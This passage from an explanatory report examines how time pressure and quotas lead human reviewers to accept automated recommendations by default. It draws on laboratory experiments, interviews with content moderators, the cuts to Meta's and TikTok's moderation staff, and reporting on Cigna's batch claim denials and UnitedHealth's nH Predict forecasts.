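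The system was wrong on only two pairs at each viewing time. On those pairs, seeing its verdict cut participants' accuracy by 31 percent after ten seconds of viewing and by 44 percent after two seconds. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few system errors, Hua and colleagues could easily have missed a real tendency to accept wrong advice more often under time pressure.

Participants who had guessed were much more likely to switch to the system's answer than those who felt certain, whether it was right or wrong. But participants' confidence was similar at all three viewing times. The pathologists' confidence was also nearly the same with the countdown (3.63 on a five-point scale) as without it (3.65). Rushed reviewers may therefore not notice that their judgment has got worse.

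### Drone operators

A study of military decisions shows how the choice of measure can produce a null result. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with an AI's recommendation. If they didn't decide in time, the next scenario began.

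The share of attacks depended on the scenario, and the researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI. They didn't report how often participants accepted wrong recommendations. If rushed participants followed more bad advice both to attack and to hold back, these errors could have cancelled out in the overall share of attacks. In the clear-cut scenarios, participants attacked 96 percent of the time when they should have and 2 percent of the time when they shouldn't have, which left little room for any effect.

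Participants felt less responsible for their decisions with the AI, rating their responsibility at 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. The shorter time limit also lowered the rating, but only from 73 to 71.

Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that did examine wrong advice. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an automated suggestion, and they caught fewer wrong suggestions when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

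### Time to look and time to reconsider

The results conflict partly because the experiments limit time at different steps. When the advice appears with the case, accepting it is often the quickest way to finish. But if people have already given an answer, keeping that answer is quicker than reading the advice, comparing the two and changing their mind.

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separately varied the time participants had to look at the problem and the time they had to make the final decision. The effect of the time to look depended on the task. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision, so a tight limit at that stage can reduce reliance. That fits the face-matching result, where people had little time to look but as long as they liked to reconsider.

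Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, ran two luggage-screening experiments to compare giving automated advice before and after people inspected an X-ray. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds for the inspection. When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure worsened performance with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, time pressure worsened performance only for people working without the aid. In both experiments, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

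Later papers cite these experiments for different reasons. The pathology paper cites them as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while the drone paper emphasizes that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both can be true, because people who reject more advice overall may still accept much of the bad advice.

In another experiment, crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice. When the advice came without an explanation, a 30-second limit hardly changed how often they adopted correct advice, but it made them less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They used only about 20 of the 30 seconds. Participants in the alien-prescription experiment who had advice from the start also finished early, in 41 of the recommended 60 seconds. The time allotted per case may therefore overstate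 the time reviewers spend. When the hotel-review crowdworkers stood to lose part of a bonus for mistakes, they spent 40 percent longer on the first judgment, but their accuracy barely changed.

Most of these experiments record only answers, so they don't show whether rushed people looked less or looked just as carefully and judged differently. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants had to uncover each X-ray with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much they saw before deciding. Hua and colleagues cite a similar study with medical images, in which people searched less under time pressure with an automated aid. Searching less is closer to default approval than giving a different answer, because it means skipping part of the check.

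### Does it help to show the advice later?

If people skip their own check because advice is already on the screen, delaying the advice may help. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this in three experiments with an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. They set no time limit, so the results concern only the timing of advice.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically with some pairs of faces and had to ask for it with others. They asked for it on only about a quarter of those pairs. When they had to ask, they made slightly more mistakes on pairs the AI got right and seemed to do slightly better on pairs it got wrong, though there were too few of the latter to be sure. When they did ask, they were more likely to follow the verdict than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked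 when they were unsure.

In the second experiment, people could ask for a similarity score for the two faces alongside the AI's verdict. Those who asked for the score tended to be sceptical of the verdict already, and they rejected more verdicts, including more correct ones.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They changed their answer 59 percent of the time when the AI was right, but only 16 percent of the time when they were right. They could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. The figures below are the study's percentages converted into mistakes per 1,000 decisions.

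| | Verdict shown with the faces | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong verdict after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI and never saw its verdict | – | 19 |
| Rejected a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

Fewer people gave in to the wrong verdicts they saw, but more of the AI's errors went through in total (28 compared with 21). If a person and the AI made the same mistake, nothing prompted the person to look again. The difference in total mistakes (77 compared with 68) wasn't statistically significant.

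Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also use correct advice less. The second effect matters more often when the AI is right more than nine times out of ten. They suggest delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control, and immediate advice where saving time matters more.

In the alien puzzles, the benefit of delaying the advice was clearer under time pressure. Participants with the clocks accepted 44 percent of the poor suggestions when the advice came after their first answer, compared with 59 percent when it came at the start. But the delay also increased the time per puzzle from 41 seconds to 55, so participants would finish about a quarter fewer in a shift. If an office delayed its recommendations without lowering the quota, its reviewers would not have enough time to meet it.

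It might be enough to delay advice only for people who rely heavily on AI. Swaroop and colleagues found that most participants who relied heavily on the AI in the first half of the session did so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, delaying advice raised the heavy reliers' average score on hard puzzles from about 55 to 70 percent. The others did about equally well either way and were usually faster with immediate advice.

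### A countdown is different from a quota

A participant who answers three seconds into a ten-second countdown gets no extra time for the next case, but a reviewer under a quota can use the time saved on other cases. A moderator, for example, can quickly accept twenty obvious recommendations and spend longer on one that looks odd, which the people matching faces couldn't do. This freedom could make a quota less harmful than a countdown with the same average time per case.

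But it also gives the moderator a reason to hurry through every case, even when there is time to spare. Someone who falls behind in the morning has to catch up in the afternoon, even if the afternoon's cases are harder. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which one limit for a whole task did more damage than a strict limit on each trial. They propose testing this with faces by giving people, say, ten minutes for the whole set. The pathology researchers make the same criticism of their own countdown, since pathologists in practice have to get through a volume of samples.

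The alien puzzle experiment came closest to working under a quota, because participants had a fixed shift, a recommended time per case and an instruction to treat as many patients as they could. They also accepted poor advice clearly more often under time pressure. The quota-like conditions may partly explain this, but the AI in that experiment was also wrong much more often than the face-recognition system, which made a rise easier to detect.

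### What laboratories leave out

The people who matched faces or treated aliens were doing a short online task for a small payment, and the pathologists were unpaid volunteers. None of them risked losing a shift or a contract by working too slowly. A supervisor who tracks output could create much more pressure than a red clock. But a professional who must answer for a mistake may resist the pressure better than a volunteer.

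The experiments are also short. A face-matching participant judged 78 pairs in the main task. A moderator with a quota of 1,500 items reviews that many in 25 minutes, then continues all day and for months afterwards. Over that time, a reviewer may learn which recommendations tend to be wrong, or may see so many correct ones that checking starts to seem pointless. The drone operators saw an outcome after every decision, whereas a moderator may never learn that an approval was a mistake.

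Finally, these participants could reject the advice just by choosing a different answer or typing a different number. They didn't have to justify the rejection in writing, as the Polish job-centre counsellors did. Time pressure would probably increase acceptance of advice more in a job like the counsellors' than it did in these experiments.

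## What do content moderators do under hourly targets?

Content moderators with high targets tend to choose whichever action closes an item fastest. Often they accept the automatic flag, but they may also skip the item and leave the post online. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, so it can't isolate the effect of time as an experiment can. But the people interviewed do this work all day, and they can lose pay or their jobs for being slow.

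### From flag to audit

When someone jokingly insults a friend on a profile page, a filter may recognise the insult, highlight it in yellow and send the profile to a queue that also receives posts users have reported. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin institute HIIG, describes a division of labour in which algorithms sort the content and handle some steps alone, while people get the unclear or sensitive cases. This is supposed to leave people more time for difficult decisions, but HIIG notes that it doesn't always.

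Software also affects what the moderator looks at. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes two common ways to save reviewers' time, which are grouping near-identical posts and finding the part of a video that may break the rules. But a moderator who watches only that part won't notice a violation that the software missed elsewhere in the video, or an introduction that shows the clip comes from a news report.

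The moderator then picks an action from a menu, such as removing the word or leaving the profile alone, and the next item appears. An auditor may re-check the decision later. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) of Google describe auditors who compare moderators' decisions with agreed policies. They warn that auditors' judgment can also be subjective or biased.

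### Sixteen moderators in India

Chatterjee and colleagues give the most detailed account of how targets affect these decisions, and their study is also the source of the 1,500-item quota. They interviewed 16 moderators in India, and Tania Chatterjee used screen sharing to watch some of them work. According to the University of Queensland, the moderators reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

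*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), a short article about the study, reports that moderators received vague training, had to keep up with changing policies, and were expected to be at least 95 percent accurate.

One moderator, a 28-year-old who reviewed audio for an Indian platform, could end a live stream or remove a post in two steps. De-ranking a post, which leaves it online but shows it to fewer people, took four steps. She said she "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time", and she skipped items flagged for de-ranking. As a result, posts such as impersonations often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. If each step takes two seconds, de-ranking adds four seconds, about a fifth of the 19.2 seconds the quota allows per item.

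In the university's slightly different account, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such posts altogether, because removal took only two steps. Moderators may well have done both, skipping some posts, which helps the impersonator, and removing others, which punishes users whose posts should only have reached fewer people.

Neither habit is default approval. A moderator who skips a post hasn't accepted the flag, because the recommended de-ranking doesn't happen. A moderator who removes the post has departed from the recommendation, and the platform might even record the removal as an override. Someone reading that record could mistake the removal for independent judgment, although the moderator chose it only to save two steps.

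Another moderator, who handled text and images, did approve by default. Her supervisor had told her to make sure that "none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile". The researchers saw her over the shared screen removing flagged words without considering the context, so she would have deleted the joke between friends along with real abuse. Chatterjee and colleagues found that moderators with little time frequently followed the software's cues mechanically.

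The quota may not have been the only reason. Her instructions were to clear the words, so she might have done the same with five minutes per profile. The software also often shows a post without the conversation around it, so the moderator can't tell whether an insult is a joke. A lower quota would help only if the moderator could look up the missing context and had permission to act on it.

Moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short personal list of dos and don'ts, covering violations that were easy to recognise. The legal services lawyers Lipsky described similarly fitted clients into familiar categories. Such a list can be a sign of experience, since a good moderator shouldn't need to look up the rule on obvious spam, but it is less useful for a post that fits nothing on the list.

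Besides trying to save time, moderators in the study relied on patterns they had learned to recognise, personal impressions, and knowledge they shared with colleagues. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the moderators' decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". A moderator settles on an answer that seems reasonable, and a similar post may get a different one.

The moderators had little power to object to the targets. A freelancer's work group received a message saying that people who couldn't meet them "may leave". Many moderators were recent graduates who hoped the job would lead to a better one, and Chatterjee told the university that they were unlikely to complain while work was hard to find.

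Sixteen interviews can show that these habits exist and how moderators explain them, but not how common they are. The study had no comparison group with a lower quota, and it doesn't report how many of the moderators' decisions were wrong. Moderators usually sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so those willing to talk may have been unusually unhappy with the job. The screen-sharing makes the findings more convincing, because people who know a researcher is watching rarely cut corners to make a good impression.

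### Evidence from other workplaces

*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) draws on interviews with people who work on moderation at technology companies. One said that engineers and product managers usually build new tools "with very little input from the people who do the moderation work". This may be one reason a menu can make the milder penalty take twice as long to select as the harsher one. An engineer might not care about two extra steps, but a moderator may have to repeat them hundreds of times in a shift.

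The Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, wrote GIZ's 2026 report on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, measure and discipline work. The report draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three group consultations. The 50-second limit per task comes from one of these interviews, and the report doesn't name the company or country. In another interview, an expert on content moderation said workers couldn't skip any "tickets", which is what some firms call the items in a queue.

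The audio moderator in India could skip a slow item. Where the software doesn't allow skipping, a moderator who is running late still has to decide the item, and accepting the flag may be the quickest decision. A company that blocks skipping to stop moderators from avoiding hard cases could therefore get more default approvals, unless it also allows more time for those cases.

GIZ also describes software that tracks idle time, mouse movements and keystrokes. Such software could record moderators as idle when they stop to think or read about a political dispute on another screen. Some workers share a target with their team, so a slow decision can hurt their colleagues too. One participant in the consultations described a workplace where people weren't allowed a single mistake.

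The report also mentions a firm where a worker under strain could talk to a supervisor about a lighter workload. GIZ worries that workers lose this option when software replaces supervisors. These accounts are second-hand, and some are about people who label data for AI companies, not about moderators.

A Colombian who moderated for TikTok said, "You have to just work like a computer." Pay adds to the pressure. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, nearly all moderators' pay depends partly on their performance, and bonuses can make up a quarter of it. Outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana had a base wage of £65 a month, so missing a bonus could hurt them financially.

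Equidem, a labour rights group, interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, which Equidem staff wrote, reports that workers lost pay when they missed targets they considered unrealistic. Equidem campaigns for better conditions, so it may have emphasised the worst accounts, but its findings agree with those of the Bureau and the Indian study.

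These interviews are better evidence that moderators feel rushed than that rushing makes their decisions worse. Most of the figures for seconds per item come from workers and outside experts rather than company records. Even the leaked Accenture emails gave the hours of active review per day, not the time per post.

Moderators may be able to get some of the missing records themselves. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), researchers recovered employment contracts by having workers use their right under European data protection law to request the data a company holds about them. Similar requests might produce a moderator's handle times and audit scores, which researchers could compare with the decisions.

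### When auditors expect the wrong answer

An accuracy target may not stop moderators from accepting every flag, because the score usually measures how often a moderator agrees with an auditor, and the auditor can be wrong.

Suppose 90 of every 100 flagged profiles are easy, and everyone decides them correctly. The other 10 contain an insult that is obviously a joke to anyone who reads the conversation. The auditor, like the moderator at first, sees only the highlighted word and would remove the insult from 8 of the 10.

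| | Right decisions | Agreement with the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator who looks up the conversations and leaves the jokes alone | 100 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Moderator who clears every highlighted word | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

A requirement of 95 percent measured accuracy would fail the moderator who is always right and pass the one who never reads the context. Auditors normally check only a sample, so chance also affects the result. In a random sample of 50 decisions, the careful moderator would fall below 95 percent about 77 percent of the time, and the other moderator about 8 percent of the time. Looking up the conversation around each joke lowers both the careful moderator's speed and their measured accuracy.

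Moderators may notice this quickly. A moderator who loses a bonus for leaving a joke up has good reason to remove the next one, even after recognising it as a joke. Audit scores then improve even though the decisions get worse.

The scores would be much more accurate if the auditor also read the conversations. The careful moderator would then agree with the auditor every time, and the other one would score 90 percent and fail. But the auditor would need more time per item, and auditors may have targets of their own.

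Measuring agreement is still useful because users should get the same treatment whichever moderator sees their post, and moderators who follow personal taste instead of the policy should lose points. If a platform bans a word even in jokes, the auditor in the example is right. The score is misleading when, under the policy, context matters and the auditor doesn't check it.

Automated audits, like those the former moderator in Nairobi described to AlgorithmWatch, could make the problem worse. If the auditing software works much like the software that flagged the post, both will tend to make the same mistakes, and a moderator who corrects a mistaken flag will seem inaccurate in the audit.

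Skipped posts may not affect the score, because an audit that samples decisions can't include posts the moderator never decided on. The audio moderator could therefore have left dozens of impersonations online and still met the 95 percent requirement.

### Meta and TikTok cut their moderation staff

Meta and TikTok now employ, and may need, fewer people for this work. When it announced its move away from outside vendors in March, Meta (2026) said it would introduce newer AI systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods. It expects them to take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare people some of the worst material.

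Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that the company wants to automate 90 percent of its review tasks, for both ads and posts, by the end of 2026. The headline incorrectly describes this figure as a share of staff.

Telus, a Canadian firm that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract. A minority union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation against workers who exercised their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

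In Dublin, another Meta contractor, Covalen, said in April 2026 that about 700 jobs were at risk, after announcing 300 redundancies in late 2025. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks job losses, links the newer cuts to Meta's plan to use fewer outside moderators.

TikTok dismissed about 300 moderation staff in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany in 2025, according to *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026). In July 2026 it announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40 percent of its workforce there, mostly in its moderation and safety department. Bloomberg put the cuts in Dublin at about 300. *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok is also closing its Nashville office and laying off 250 people, including moderation staff.

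AI may not explain all of these cuts. TikTok told The Straits Times (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026) that it was reorganising and moving some of the work to central hubs, and it didn't attribute the layoffs to AI. Israel reports that the platforms are also moving work to cheaper countries. Some of the jobs lost in Europe may therefore have moved elsewhere, possibly with higher quotas.

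### What the remaining reviewers do

Meta plans to keep people to design, train and evaluate its AI systems and to make the riskiest decisions, such as those on reports to the police and appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. In an appeal, the reviewer must confirm or reject a decision the company has already made, often through its software, and the user stays locked out if the reviewer approves it by default.

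Other people label examples that companies use to train or test AI, which the industry calls annotation. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that more than 500 of the 720 roles at risk at Covalen were in annotation, so moving to that work may not protect moderators from losing their jobs. When annotators are hurried, a model trained on their labels can learn their mistakes. If they mark every highlighted insult as abuse, the next version of the filter will probably remove more jokes.

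Harrison Dupré reported that Meta employees had told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now trying to moderate its platforms. One employee said they had tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed. Employees also said users now have more trouble getting a wrong decision fixed.

TikTok's cuts in Ireland could have a similar effect. In an open letter that Israel quotes, a union says those at risk include people who write the rules and specialists in local languages and contexts. A moderator who is unsure about a post might have asked one of them. With nobody to ask, the moderator has to spend longer on the post or guess, and guessing is much easier under a tight quota.

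Meta reports that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people. If people get 5 percent of moderation decisions wrong, the AI would get about 4.4 percent wrong, which over millions of posts would spare many users a wrongful removal. But reviewers who had 20 seconds per post and did not see the surrounding conversation might have made fewer mistakes than the AI if they had been given more time and context.

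Neither company seems to have published how many cases each remaining reviewer now handles, so it is unclear whether the number has risen. The number could also be misleading, because reviewers can have fewer cases but more work. For example, each reviewer might have received 1,500 items a shift, of which 1,350 needed 10 seconds each and 150 needed 90 seconds each, for a total of seven and a half hours. If AI then took over all the easy items and the company laid off four out of five reviewers, each remaining reviewer would get 750 items, half as many as before, but would need almost 19 hours to review them properly.

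The average item now needs 90 seconds of review instead of 18, but these reviewers' budget per item has only doubled, from 19.2 to 38.4 seconds. Although AI now handles over 90 percent of the items, the company could have cut only about half of its reviewers without leaving the rest too little time.

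## What do internal records show about the review of medical claims?

Most figures on content moderators' speed come from the moderators themselves, but journalists have obtained some of American health insurers' own records, and a federal court has ordered one insurer to hand over many more. At Cigna, managers tracked how many cases each physician closed. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, staff reportedly had to keep patients' nursing-home stays close to the length that software predicted.

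### From request to denial

American health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment either beforehand, through prior authorization, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. Software or a nurse usually screens the case first. At Cigna and other insurers, a nurse can approve payment alone. If the nurse thinks the insurer should refuse, or isn't sure, the case goes to a medical director. Medical directors therefore mostly see cases that somebody has already proposed to refuse or couldn't decide. Many states require a physician to make the final decision on a denial, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment or with a large bill. Regulators expect that physician to read the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply medical judgment.

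Insurers save money by denying claims, so haste isn't the only possible reason for a high denial rate. EviCore, a firm that reviews prior authorizations for insurers, promises to save them three dollars for every dollar they spend on it, according to an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. EviCore's salespeople have boasted of a 15 percent increase in denials.

### Cigna's batch denials

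Former insurance executives said processing one denial can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician Cigna had recruited to find savings, developed a cheaper method with his team. They listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses, and software marked a claim for denial if its procedure wasn't listed for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna called the list PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Medical directors then signed the denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files.

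In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's physicians had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Because this is an average over batches, it doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

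Muney said that reviewing each claim by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. At four minutes per claim, 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, or two months' work for more than 60 full-time physicians.

The savings on each claim were too small to pay for processing it in the usual way. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it later did. A company presentation estimated that the change would produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each denial had cost even $200 to process in the usual way, Cigna would have spent about $3.6 million to save $2.4 million.

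Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test, although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna physician upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so it would rarely have learned of its mistakes through appeals.

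Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said that patients had already received the care, so the system affected only who paid. It denied that physicians could reject claims without examining them, but didn't explain what they examined. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted the company's account of the system's purpose because Cigna had been paying these claims before.

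If the former employees are right, physicians would have approved PXDX's decisions by default even without a quota. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly counts of the PXDX cases they had cleared, but two former Cigna doctors said the claims arrived without even basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. Even a physician with five minutes to spare would have had almost nothing to check without opening the file, and the system saved money because physicians didn't open it.

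### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Cigna's medical directors also decided individual cases, for which they did have patient records. According to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), the company sent more than 70 physicians a monthly spreadsheet that let them compare their output with their colleagues'. The spreadsheets for January and February 2022 gave each type of case a handle time: four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and two to five for most drug requests.

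Cigna said these figures were the average times its medical directors took. Debby Day, who worked there as a medical director from 2005 to 2022, understood them as the most time she should spend. Both may be right, since managers can turn an average into a limit by expecting everyone to match it.

The spreadsheet also gave each physician a percentage score. Cigna wouldn't say how it calculated the score, so the reporters worked out a formula:

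score = number of cases × minutes allotted per case ÷ minutes worked

For a physician who handled several types of case, they added up the minutes allotted to each. The formula reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the physicians listed and came within 1 to 2 percentage points for all but one of the others.

A physician who works eight hours on nothing but prior authorizations has 480 minutes:

| Average time per case | Cases in eight hours | Score |
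|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 120 | 100% |
| 5.7 minutes | 84 | 70% |
| 8 minutes | 60 | 50% |

In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required a score of at least 70 percent, and warned that it could dismiss her if she failed. If she needed eight minutes to review a case properly, she could close 84 in a day by giving 56 of them the full eight minutes and the other 28 one minute each. Meeting the 70 percent target this way would leave a third of the patients with almost no review.

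The target was slightly below the median score, so more than half of Day's colleagues were meeting it. They may have been more efficient or checking less. Day asked how often patients won appeals against medical directors' decisions, which would have helped show which explanation was right, but she said nobody would tell her.

Day found mistakes in the files that nurses sent her. One nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. Another had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation, which Day said would certainly have led to a denial. A reviewer would need to read the medical record to notice either mistake, because the recommendation alone might look reasonable.

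### What did the score measure?

Cigna said the figure compared the time a medical director spent on medical judgment with the time spent on other work, such as meetings and training. It denied that the figure was a productivity score or measured speed. It also called the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet inaccurate but wouldn't say what was wrong with it.

Cigna's description and the reporters' formula are partly compatible. The company could have estimated the time each physician spent on medical judgment by multiplying their number of cases by the average handle time. But that estimate is accurate only for physicians who take the average time per case. A physician who spends all day on prior authorizations at eight minutes each would appear to have spent half the day on something else. Some medical directors also scored above 100 percent, which would be impossible if the score were a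 share of their working time.

Cigna's statements about how it used the score are also hard to reconcile. It said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing and not to evaluate medical directors, but later said managers might discuss an unusual score with the person who had it. One of Day's managers called the spreadsheet the "productivity dashboard" in a written evaluation. In a 2019 email, her boss listed transaction volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna said pay did not depend on denials or handle time, but a physician with fixed hours can raise volume only by spending less time on each case or on other duties.

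Day refused to work faster. She complained to human resources, took leave for depression and retired in 2022. Cigna called her a "disgruntled former employee" and said an internal review of her complaint had found no wrongdoing. It also said patients often need quick prior authorization decisions. The company was "reassessing" its use of the dashboard because it had caused confusion.

### Is it quicker to deny or to pay?

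Day and another former medical director said that Cigna's physicians used the phrase "click and close" for quickly accepting a nurse's recommendation. The nurse had already written the explanation for the denial, so the medical director could paste it in and open the next case. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," Day said. Cigna responded that it forbids medical directors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and that it had never heard the phrase "click and close."

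It also argued that a physician in a hurry would save time by approving payment, because a denial requires a closer reading of the records, a letter, and sometimes a second opinion or a call to the patient's doctor. If that is right, a speed target would encourage medical directors to override nurses and pay, much as the patent office's quota encouraged examiners to grant patents.

But Cigna is comparing a careful denial with a careless approval. The steps it lists are the ones that "click and close" would skip. A former medical director who asked not to be named also said that denying was far quicker than approving, because the nurse had already written the language for the denial. A physician who wanted to approve a claim presumably had to read enough of the file to see why the nurse was wrong.

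A medical director who approved every claim would also be easy to notice. Nurses can approve claims on their own, so Cigna gains nothing from a physician who only approves them, and each approval costs it money. A careless denial costs the company nothing unless the patient appeals.

The former physicians' account of how a denial could take seconds is more convincing than Cigna's reply, but it comes from only two people. Cigna could test it by comparing how long its medical directors spent on denials and on approvals, and by checking whether those with the highest scores denied more often. Rucker and Armstrong's article includes neither analysis.

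### What nH Predict forecasts

The dispute at UnitedHealth is about a different kind of target. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, lets people get their benefits through a private Medicare Advantage plan. When a member leaves the hospital but isn't ready to go home, the plan may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. NaviHealth manages these stays for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers.

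The nH Predict software compares the patient with a database of six million others. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that the software estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need, how much function they may regain, what help they will need after discharge and how likely they are to have to return to hospital.

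About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work for naviHealth. They can approve care or extend a stay but can't deny either. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors decides. UnitedHealth says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict. KFF Health News's *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a naviHealth spokesperson as saying that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only."

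In at least one patient's records, a physician cited the forecast when asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage. Ross and Herman, reporters for the medical news site STAT, found that the physician, a medical director at naviHealth, had referred to her predicted stay of 16.6 days. The payment denial came two days later. Her insurer was a different company that had hired naviHealth. The records show that the forecast could reach the person who decides on denials, though they don't prove that the physician relied on it.

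The forecast can also matter before a medical director sees the case. UnitedHealth says coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary, although they choose the final date. A patient whose review falls on day 16 can lose coverage about then, but might have had another week of therapy if the coordinator had scheduled the review for day 25.

### A target of 1 percent

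According to STAT's *Denied by AI*, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and pressed employees to follow the projections almost exactly or face dismissal. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices, dates the target to 2023 in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

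A 1 percent margin on 16.6 days is about four hours. Because the target was an average across patients, a longer stay for one could offset a shorter stay for another. Whether that left staff any freedom depends on how many patients managers included in the average.

Suppose a coordinator has 50 patients, each with a forecast of 17 days. The forecasts total 850 days, so the margin is 8.5 days. Extending two patients' stays by a week each would exceed it unless others left early. Suppose also that the forecast is right on average, but the time each patient needs typically differs from it by about seven days. A coordinator who gave every patient exactly the right number of days would still overshoot the margin about 43 percent of the time by chance. Across 10,000 patients, these differences would mostly cancel out, and the company would almost never overshoot. A target that is reasonable for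 a whole company can therefore penalize individual coordinators who made the right decisions.

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the forecast. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies this. The company's main defence is that only physicians deny care, but coordinators held to the forecast would still have a reason to refer patients to a medical director around the predicted date, even if the director never saw the prediction.

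### How many denials were wrong?

The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth's plan stopped paying for his nursing-home care after about 19 days. His family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year, until he died.

Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that, according to the complaint, patients who appealed such denials won more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 0.2 percent appealed. The plaintiffs treat the reversals as a 90 percent error rate for the software. But since only about 2 of every 1,000 denied patients appealed, the results don't show whether the other 998 denials were right. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which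 would make denials look worse than they were, but many patients with good cases may have been too ill to appeal.

Other court filings give different figures. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) says that patients overturned more than 80 percent of the prior authorization denials they appealed. UnitedHealth replies that this figure appears to rest on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market, and denies that it is true of its own decisions. In a separate suit against UnitedHealth's directors and officers, the *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) by Länsförsäkringar Fondförvaltning and the Employees' Retirement System of the State of Rhode Island says that patients won 99.7 percent of their appeals against denials of post-acute rehabilitation (care after a hospital stay). These are all claims by parties to the lawsuits,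 and none gives an error rate for all denials.

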